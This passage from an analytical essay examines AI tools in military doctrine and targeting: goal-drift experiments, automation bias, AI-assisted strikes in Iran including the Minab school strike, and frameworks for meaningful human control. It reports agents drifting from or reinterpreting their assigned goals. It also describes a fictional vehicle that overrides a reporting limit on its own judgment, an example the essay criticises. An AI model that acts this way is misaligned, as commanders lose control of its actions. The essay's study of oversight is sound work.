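Computer scientists call it "goal drift" when an AI agent departs from its instructed goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated investment fund for 30 steps. The agents were told to maximize profit, but they received news and messages pressing them to reduce emissions instead. Drift was essentially the share of the budget in stocks that were wrong for the assigned goal. Over ten runs each, the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini did drift.

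Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini and gave them the record of its drifting decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although neither had drifted when it started from the beginning. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. An armed force that replaces its model therefore cannot assume that the new model will correct the old one's work, especially if the new model reads the old drafts.

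In another version, the goal changed partway from reducing emissions to making a profit. Most of the models that took over put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought under the old goal. Doctrine writers could make a similar mistake if they write new passages to fit a commander's new intent but leave in older ones that contradict it. Clearer instructions sometimes help. In a related test, GPT-5-mini did much better when its prompt stated that the goal applied to stocks it already held. But the effects of taking over were quite different in a second setting, an emergency room where agents decided which patients to treat first, so the results may not carry over to military work.

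*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) separates two failures that a single drift score would combine. In "commitment drift", the goal is no longer in the material the model is reading. In "binding drift", the goal is still there, but the model no longer connects it to the thing it concerns. For example, a drafting tool might stop receiving the sentence that explains why brigades keep a reserve, and restoring the sentence would fix that. If the tool has the sentence but applies it to reserves of ammunition instead of troops, sending it again will probably not help.

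### Texts that models rewrite many times

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used a design closer to the revision of a manual. Six models each performed three tasks on 20 texts, with every output becoming the next input for 50 steps. The study ran five chains for each combination of model, task and text, or 1,800 in all. Some models moved the texts in opposite directions on qualities such as how positive they sounded. Running several chains from the same text shows whether changes accumulate in one direction or cancel out. The numerical illustration of drift relied on an assumption about this.

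*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses a much simpler statistical model to show that rare words and phrases disappear first when a program repeatedly learns from its own output. Replacing a smaller share of the text each time slows the loss but does not prevent it. A manual on river crossings might first lose its only paragraph on crossing upstream at night, unless a reviewer noticed and restored it.

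The document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues can also inform the design of a test of drift. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, each of which lowered the score by at least 10 points in a single round trip. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs. At that rate, a trial with five manuals would have about a 9% chance of including none. Longer documents also suffered more damage. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 had preserved about 91% of a short document and 60% of one ten times as long. Laban and colleagues also tried using GPT 5.4 to judge how similar two documents were, but general-purpose measures of this kind captured at most a quarter of the variation in their detailed scores, so a test of doctrine should use human judges.

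### A direct test of drift

None of these studies combines a doctrinal text, repeated revision and people who approve each version. An armed force could run such a test with a 20-page manual on river crossings. A commander would write a reference statement of the manual's 12 purposes, including the reason for keeping a reserve. The organizers would then prepare a packet of 30 reports for each of ten revisions. Most packets would favor speed, as real exercise logs might, but one would contain a good reason to change the manual, such as an enemy that had learned to wait at the bridges.

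Forty teams, each with a writer and an approving officer, would then revise the manual ten times. Twenty teams would work without AI, and the other twenty would use it to summarize reports and draft changes. In each group, half the teams would compare every draft only with the previous version, and the other half would also compare it with the reference statement. All teams would receive the same packets in the same order, so that differences between the groups would come from the AI or the reference statement. Half of the AI teams could switch to a newer model after the fifth revision to test for inherited drift.

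Officers who had taken no part in the revisions would score the original manual and several later versions from each team. They would read the copies in random order and in a uniform layout, without dates or team names. For each of the 12 purposes, a copy would get 2 points if a brigade following it would serve the purpose, 1 if that was doubtful and 0 if the brigade would defeat the purpose, for a maximum of 24. A separate score would show whether the team had responded to the enemy's new behavior, since a team that changed nothing could otherwise get full marks. Some copies would appear twice, to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The officers would also guess which copies came from AI teams, because the writing style might reveal this.

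Suppose the original manual scores 24. If teams without the reference statement average 18 after ten revisions, whether or not they use AI, AI is not making the loss worse. If AI teams without the statement average 12 while AI teams with it average 18, AI adds to the loss and the statement offsets that addition. A score that falls after the first revision and then stays level would indicate that the loss happened once and did not accumulate.

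The organizers could not tell drift from adaptation by the scores alone, so they would show each approving officer the combined effect of the ten revisions and ask whether the officer had chosen it. Dropping the reserve would count as adaptation if the officer had done so knowingly, even though it conflicts with the reference statement, and as drift if not.

The 400 revisions would take about 200 working days at half a day each, plus the time of the approving officers and scorers. Each team would finish in weeks, so its members would remember the early versions better than real doctrine writers do, who may inherit a manual from someone who left years ago. The test might therefore understate drift, although packets that mostly favor speed could exaggerate it. In a second stage, planners could use each team's manual in a simulated crossing and add the results to the team's next packet. That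 would complete the update cycle, but the teams would then have different evidence, making it harder to tell what caused any difference between them.

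## Whether people catch the errors AI makes

Line-by-line review of AI drafts and a commander's final approval of AI plans both work only if people notice the errors. No published experiment appears to have measured how often reviewers miss AI errors in draft doctrine. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on identifying aircraft, two exercises for Army officers, and the American air campaign against Iran in 2026.

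Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission), as when a driver runs out of fuel because the warning light is broken. People can also reject good advice because it comes from software, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

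### The West Point experiment

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. Over-reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Participants were more likely to change their answers if the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested.

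In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment at West Point, which trains future U.S. Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

Each participant practiced on five aircraft and then classified ten more as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The time limit was 10 or 7 seconds, and some pictures hid part of the aircraft. In most trials, the participant gave a first answer, received a recommendation and could then change the answer. Some trials included no advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training"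 or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed the answer, according to the main text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it after advice from an extensively tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
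| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier trials analyzed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues report two sets of switching rates without explaining why. In both, cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the public. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so the researchers also looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the recommendation. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 trials, and the public in 143 of 1,592.

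These shares overstate how reliable people were, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. The estimates in the last row cover only trials with wrong advice and adjust for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and beliefs about AI. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and members of the public did so more than one time in six.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. This comparison looks doubtful. They write that they counted only trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 516 is very close to the number of trials with any AI advice, which would be about 524 (236 cadets in five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions). If the total includes nearly all of those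 trials, many of the supposed rejections came from cadets who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

The adviser's label affected the cadets more than it affected the public. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-judged trust. That interpretation is reasonable because a tested tool normally deserves more trust, but in this experiment the label and the accuracy of the advice were both determined by chance, so the label was no guide to whether the advice was right. If a headquarters approves an AI tool for doctrine work, the approval could similarly make reviewers less careful, even on subjects where the tool was never tested.

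Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped the cadets do better, but concede that "we cannot definitively prove that within the confines of this paper". The cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, who would have scored about 50% by guessing. This matters because someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little basis for rejecting advice. Cadets were also more often male, knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. The statistical adjustments account for some of these differences but cannot rule out the influence of others, such as the kind of person who applies to West Point. A fair test of the training would randomly assign some cadets to receive it before the experiment and others to receive it afterward.

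Officers with 20 years' service might do better or worse than cadets, and Kahn and colleagues recommend testing them. The design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants always received a recommendation before they could revise an answer. This limitation matters a good deal for doctrine, because when an AI summary omits a report, the reviewer sees no bad advice to reject.

More accurate tools might make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Doctrine writers now find sources that AI has invented, which may at least keep them suspicious. If a later model almost never invents sources, its remaining errors could be harder to catch.

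### Exercises at the Army War College

The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, but planners who use a chatbot often see its answer first. This happened in a wargame at the U.S. Army War College on July 18, 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe how a team on a course for senior headquarters staff used Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers discouraged the team from using AI at first, but the team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it.

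Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. The players realized this about 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe that the plan had anchored the team, becoming the starting point for everyone's thinking, and that the delay nearly made the team lose the game.

In an exercise on July 1, Army strategists in their basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and neither did the students' papers or the AI. The lead facilitator noticed the gap from experience with other classes, which had stopped discussing Taiwan once it became less prominent in the news. The students did not simply copy the AI, since their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation.

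Wilcox and Metcalf observed these events but did not measure error rates or compare the results with those of a similar team working without AI. They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". A team without AI might have anchored on a confident colleague's plan in the same way. They also use the Taiwan case to argue that generative AI is by design unable to reason about unprecedented situations, which is far more than one exercise can establish. The students missed Taiwan too, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

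Still, the Donovan case shows that a player could keep trusting a plan after the team had found its flaw. Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through before consulting AI. Participants in the West Point experiment had to do this, which may have helped them resist bad advice. A doctrine reviewer who starts with a finished AI paragraph is more like the Donovan team.

### The rate of AI-suggested targets in Iran

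The U.S. war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, put human review under much greater pressure. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven helped identify targets, match them with units and weapons, and generate courses of action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a related data platform had shortened targeting timelines "from days into seconds." He did not say how much time people had to examine each target.

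Srivatsan cited a rate of about 42 suggested targets an hour, which comes to about 1,000 in 24 hours. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The official figure, however, is for targets struck. On March 2, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as Sentinel Assam reported. Defense One (2026) reported the same first-day total from military fact sheets and statements.

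Caine also said the campaign resulted from months, and in some cases years, of planning against that set of targets, so people had probably chosen many of them before the war. AI helped choose some. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how Maven and Claude helped generate and prioritize targets, citing a *Washington Post* report of March 4. But neither Caine nor Stanley said how many targets AI helped choose. Unless a separate count exists, the rate of 42 an hour looks like a count of strikes that later writers turned into a count of AI suggestions.

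The first day was also exceptional. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* cites U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, for that total. The second day therefore added only about 250 targets, or roughly ten an hour. The total was 5,500 by March 11, according to The Washington Post (2026), and above 13,000 by April 6, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The average over those 38 days was about 14 an hour.

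Even an accurate hourly rate would not show how carefully people checked each target, because many analysts can work at once and can start well before the strikes. If each of 1,000 targets needed two hours of checking, 100 analysts could finish in 20 working hours each, but ten would need 200 hours each. The number of reviewers is not public. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* mentions reports that planners added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, which suggests the workload was heavy.

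### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts of the dead, most of them children, range from about 150 to 180.

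The Pentagon has been slow to explain what happened. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported in May that the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The inquiry was still unpublished on October 23. Most of what the public knows about it comes from officials who spoke to reporters, often anonymously.

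These accounts agree that the data were old. A person familiar with the preliminary findings said that Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*). The school's site had once been part of a military compound. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese report on American press coverage, adds that satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. In 2019, at least six years before the strike, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, also describes the missed note and the unconnected systems.

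AI's part in the strike is disputed. Klare notes that officials told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, but he also writes that the site had been on an AI-generated target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who blamed the people who built the target lists and studied the images. They said the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades.

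Accounts in September gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. The headline mentions only AI, but the summary lists overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. According to 凤凰网, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

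These accounts may be compatible. People could have put the compound on a list years ago and failed to update the entry. Maven could then have recommended the site from that entry, and staff could have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the data were current. The failure to recheck the site would then be an error of omission, a type of error the West Point experiment could not test for. But this is a reconstruction, and confirming it would require the inquiry's findings and Maven's records.

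Regardless of what Maven did, the review procedure had a weakness, because a person had to become suspicious before software looked for changes. Albergotti writes that people would normally have looked over each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images in detail. But a reviewer with an outdated file had little reason to be suspicious. The New York Times (2026) also reported that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war.

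Albergotti argues that more AI could have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search would have turned up the school. He has a point about this error, which involved comparing images and searching public records. People also misread images. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly and Maven about 60%. Maven has changed since then, and recognizing a building is different from knowing that it has become a school.

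Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help if the software checks every target automatically. Staff would also have to know what it does not check, or they could make the same assumption about it that some reportedly made about Maven.

### Reviewing a target and reviewing a draft

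Someone who reviews a draft manual has a different job from someone who checks a target.

| | Aircraft picture | Target | Doctrinal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | Final check in the last 24 to 48 hours, among many other targets | Weeks or months |
| Feedback | Practice rounds only | Often within hours or days of the strike | Months or years later, if ever |
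| What would reveal an error | The shape of the aircraft | Recent images or local records | Reports the draft omits, or the purpose of the old wording |

Doctrine reviewers have time to look up a source, call an expert or put the draft aside until the next day, so the error rates from the West Point experiment should not apply to them. But the Minab case shows that time helps only if somebody uses it to check the information that is wrong. More years passed between the analyst's note and the strike than many manuals go without a revision, and the old description of the site apparently was still not corrected.

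People get much worse feedback on doctrine than on strikes. According to 凤凰网, some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the Minab strike. Suppose a revision weakens a manual's instruction to keep a reserve, and two years later a brigade without one is defeated at a river crossing. The brigade might blame poor scouting, bad weather or a determined enemy in its report. Even if the missing reserve was the main cause, perhaps nobody will connect the defeat with the new wording, and the reviewer who approved the change may never learn of the mistake.

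An error in doctrine is also harder to see than an error about a target. A recent photograph may settle whether a building is a school, but whether "Consider keeping a reserve" is a bad instruction depends on what commanders want and how the enemy fights. Summers describes a similar division in British targeting, where a legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out. Summers points out that no fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question. Much of a doctrine reviewer's work involves questions like that one, so two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a sentence is wrong.

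The findings that apply best to doctrine review are about how people miss errors. Reviewers could anchor on a polished draft, treat an approved tool as reliable on every subject, or assume a source is current because no warning appears. They could make these mistakes even without a ten-second deadline. But the evidence that these habits affect doctrine is indirect, and it does not show how often they would.

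Adding reviewers is an obvious remedy, and doctrine offices already send drafts to several headquarters for comment. If one reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation 8.3% of the time, the cadets' estimated rate, and a second does so independently, both will accept it only about 0.7% of the time. That calculation fails if both reviewers rely on the same faulty source. The New York Times reported that the Minab investigators examined the work of Central Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite images. Three organizations were involved, and the school was still hit. Six headquarters could likewise approve a draft manual after reading the same AI summary of 30 reports, without opening any of the reports.

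## What meaningful human control requires when the system keeps changing

If six headquarters approve a draft manual after reading the same AI summary, they all take part in the decision, but none of them has much control over what the manual leaves out. Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have worked on a similar problem since the early 2010s in the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. They want to preserve what they call meaningful human control. In the account philosophers have since developed, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its results must be traceable to people who understand the system and answer for it. Armed forces keep revising manuals and planning tools, so having this control over one version does not guarantee having it over the next.

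### A phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons

*Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) credits supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, argued in *Killer Robots* (2013) that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Others then adopted the phrase without "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase could now mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. The same ambiguity arises with doctrine, since an officer can control every change to a sentence without controlling the manual's overall instructions to brigades.

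The older phrase "human in the loop" is still common, and the White House uses it in its policy on AI and nuclear weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for meaningful human control instead, but grants that the loop is appealing as a simple picture of how people relate to automated processes. The phrase places a person in the process but specifies very little about what the person can do there, so it applies even to someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

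### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wrote *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* to supply a theory they thought policymakers and engineers lacked. They started from work on free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it can respond to reasons and is their own. A phobia may stop someone from helping a stranger despite good reasons to help, and brainwashing produces decisions that are not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements from individuals to systems of people and machines, which gave them two necessary conditions for control.

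The first condition is tracking. The system has to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behavior would change if those reasons or facts did. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition, although it seemed to work perfectly. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it had learned to detect snow and would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

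The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helped design or use the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

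Neither condition requires a person to be present at the last moment. A drunk driver may be unable to decide responsibly when the crash happens, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Similarly, a doctrine writer can share control of a river crossing that takes place two years after the manual is published.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, provided they are human. That choice matters for doctrine because a writer may want a shorter manual, while a software developer may want more officers to approve the tool's plans. If the commanders' reasons are the relevant ones, somebody has to record them. A system can also meet both conditions without being good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both and is plainly to blame.

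### From version 1 to version 10

In the example of the manual whose instruction to keep a reserve weakened over several revisions, suppose the colonel who approved version 1 had once watched a brigade without a reserve lose a bridgehead. A brigade that follows version 1 has troops to send when something unexpected happens, so the manual tracks the commanders' reason for wanting a reserve. The colonel can explain the instruction and expects to answer for it, so version 1 also meets the tracing condition.

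By version 10 the manual reads only "Consider keeping a reserve", and the colonel has retired. The manual no longer tracks the commanders' reason, because a brigade that follows it may have no troops to send. Understanding and responsibility are also split between people, as they were between the programmers and the commanders. The new approving officer knows that she will answer for the manual but has seen only the latest change. The writer who made the fourth change understood its effect but regarded it as a question of wording and left responsibility to whoever signed.

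One condition can fail without the other. Suppose the original instruction survives to version 10 only because nobody got around to changing it. Brigades still keep reserves, as commanders want, but if nobody in the doctrine office knows why the instruction is there, the next person who needs to save space may cut it. Or suppose the approving officer knowingly drops the reserve against the wishes of the commanders the manual serves. The tracing condition is met, because she understands the change and will answer for it, but the manual no longer tracks the relevant reasons.

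A planning tool can change in less visible ways. For version 1, for example, a division commander and a developer choose the scoring together and give surprise a high weight. The commander has watched the tool fail in exercises and knows it never proposes keeping a reserve. By version 10, the developer has replaced the language model twice, raised the penalty for lost units and adjusted the tool to favor the kinds of plans officers approve. It now ranks an assault across two bridges first, and officers usually agree.

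Their agreement is weak evidence, because the tool may be responding to what officers tend to approve, much as the classifier responded to snow. Someone could test this by changing the facts, placing the enemy at both bridges to see whether the ranking changes. They could also change the reasons, by adding that supply trucks will need the bridges afterward. A tool that tracks the commander's reasons should then rank any plan that relies on shelling the bridges lower. As for tracing, the first commander has moved to another post, the new one has never seen the tool fail, and the developer knows the new weights but not why surprise mattered.

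Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make this check unduly difficult. A developer who lists a new penalty for casualties under "improvements to scoring" neglects the designer's duty, even if the new penalty is better.

### Advance control directives

If the final approval comes too late to give a person much control, commanders could state what they want earlier. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that a commander sign an advance control directive before an autonomous system begins a mission that people will be unable to supervise, whether because the system acts too fast, because it does almost nothing for weeks, or because there are too many machines to follow at once. The proposal is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, which patients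 can sign to set out which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. In simulation, they slow down a fast cyber defense, or speed up a submarine drone's long patrol, until a person can judge each decision. The directive describes the system, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may carry out. It also sets out the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which behavior, and what the system must log. The commander who signs it needs detailed knowledge of the system. More senior commanders need a summary of the main decision points and would generally accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the system. After the operation, the team uses what it has learned to prepare the directive for the next one.

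Devitt borrows from medical law the idea that consent is only as good as the information behind it. A commander who is given only facts selected to suit someone else's agenda has not made a free decision and cannot bear moral responsibility for the result. By that standard, an officer who approves version 10 of a doctrine or decision procedure after seeing only what changed since version 9 has given poorly informed consent.

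Devitt wrote about autonomous weapons and vehicles, and the method would need a change to suit planning software. She assumes that the system cannot depart from what the commander authorized. But if a developer replaces the model a week after the commander signs the directive, the commander has authorized a version that is no longer in use. A directive for planning software would have to name the version it covers and expire when that version is replaced.

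### Disciplined initiative for machines

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use Devitt's term for a looser arrangement. They understand meaningful human control as direct supervision with the power to intervene, and object that it gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. They would extend mission command to machines, letting software decide how to achieve the commander's purpose. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, disciplined initiative is a subordinate's duty to act independently, but within the commander's intent, toward the end state the commander wants.

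Their fictional example is a driverless vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander gives the order aloud, in ordinary language, and the vehicle's software offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one and puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above normal limits, and must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. It repeats the mission and its main limits to the commander before setting off.

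The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3% and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a request that doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it.

In this scheme, the commander writes the intent for each mission and renews it whenever a question comes back to the commander under one of the reporting limits. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that software would also need a machine-readable version of the intent. They want experience with these systems to inform doctrine and design, so that both stay in line with the commander's tolerance for risk.

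The vehicle's detour exceeded a limit because its software calculated that the purpose mattered more, and the story is written so that the software was right. A planning tool that set aside a commander's limit on casualties by similar reasoning could be badly wrong. The approval also came when turning back would have taken time the soldier did not have, so it was closer to an acknowledgment than a decision. A commander could keep more control by saying beforehand which limits may be exceeded when communications fail.

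Hepworth and colleagues also argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people make the decisions that lead to deployment. They place accountability partly with the military unit as a whole. This is not enough to meet the tracing condition, because everyone in a unit's chain can be responsible for something while nobody in it understands what the software now does.

### Synthesized Command and Control

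The third proposal, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), puts the intent into the software. Annett and Giordano first described it in April 2026 as a way to combine human judgment with machine speed. People would have to approve actions at set thresholds of escalation, software would keep auditable decision logs, and commanders would allow less autonomy when the risks were higher.

By May the same two researchers had changed their emphasis. Their *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, argues that by the time software prompts a person to approve a strike, it has already positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that limit the choice. Stopping for approval at every earlier step would slow the process, so they want developers to translate the commander's intent into constraints and numerical weights that shape every automated decision along the way.

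They explain the weights with an idea from signal processing. An audio equalizer turns some frequencies up and others down. SYNTHComm would treat software's behavior as a mixture of slow and fast components, where f stands for how quickly a component changes. Commander's intent and policy change slowly, and reactions to a new radar contact change fast. A(f) is the software's own activity and W(f) is the weight that its designers give to each component. The governed behavior S(f) is the result of applying one to the other, presumably by multiplication:

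S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

If the weight W is 1 for the slow components and 0.3 for some of the fast ones, the mission stays constant while the software's quick reactions have less effect. The weights can vary with the mission and the risk.

The scheme is still a sketch, with no experiment or worked military example. Annett and Giordano do not say who writes the weights. They treat configuring the constraints as part of command, but a commander would almost certainly need engineers to do it, who would make many small judgments about what the commander meant. They also do not say when the intent should be renewed.

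A more basic weakness of the filter is that it preserves whatever changes slowly, including drift. If the weight on surprise falls a little with each of ten updates over two years, the filter lets the decline through. Only a comparison with a fixed reference statement would distinguish a commander's lasting purpose from a gradual departure from it.

### Agents that interpret their orders

All three proposals assume that software will carry a person's intent forward without replacing it. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that agents built on language models break this assumption. (The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) She is concerned with agents that combine reports and sensor data or manage a battle, and identifies four features that make them useful:

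- **Initiative.** The agent decides when to collect more data and when to ask a person. Even if its developers write a rule about when to ask, a language model may interpret that rule.
- **Interpretation.** It reconciles conflicting evidence, such as a drone video of four vehicles and a patrol's report of "a small convoy".
- **Pursuit of goals.** Told to maintain air superiority over a sector, it sets its own smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change. In doing so it reworks what the commander meant.
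- **Memory.** It draws on earlier events, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the officer watching.

Each feature moves a judgment from people to software. Diplomats negotiating on autonomous weapons at the United Nations now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Davidovic thinks any version of that requirement implies at least that human judgment must be part of the explanation of why an outcome occurred. She argues that if an AI agent selected the evidence and reworked the goal, the person's judgment explains too little of the outcome.

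She answers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She replies that the agent's later choices can put too much distance between that judgment and the outcome. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works, but she thinks they could follow its decisions in real time only with the help of another AI system, which would also do some interpreting. The third is that a person still makes the final decision. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer withheld the evidence of his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the mistake.

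The comparison is persuasive and closely fits doctrine writing, where a writer who asks an AI tool what 30 reports have in common is in the prosecutor's position. But the writer has weeks to check the reports, so Davidovic's point about real-time supervision is much weaker there than in a command post. Commanders also depended on staffs to select evidence and interpret orders long before AI, but a superior can hold a staff officer to account. Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest against agents that do this work during a battle. She notes that there is no public evidence that the commercial battle-management platform in her main example runs on a language-model agent, although she gives good reasons to expect such systems.

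Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends that governments stop relying on human judgment as the main safeguard where it can no longer serve that purpose, and that developers keep some of an agent's controls outside the language model.

The two "Losing the Loop" essays by Annett and Giordano, which led up to SYNTHComm, describe a more gradual loss, in which people keep their formal authority while their part in each decision shrinks.

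| Level of autonomy | What the software does | What the person does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and makes recommendations | Decides | Too much confidence in the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes courses of action | Decides, with the ranking as a guide | Fewer options under consideration |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Watches and can step in | Passive monitoring |
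| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within set missions | Designs and authorizes in advance | Responsibility spread over many people |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself | Oversees strategy from a distance | Unclear who answers for the result |

Most of the planning tools in published experiments are at level 2. A tool that kept revising an approved plan unless an officer objected would be at level 3, and a headquarters could reach that level without deciding to, simply because officers stopped objecting. Annett and Giordano stress that risk rises when people become less engaged, not merely because autonomy increases. Their scale is based on their own judgment, not measurements. The scale also makes advance authorization look more durable than it is, since at level 4 a person's authority rests on having approved a system that the next update may change.

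### Intent that is hard to write down

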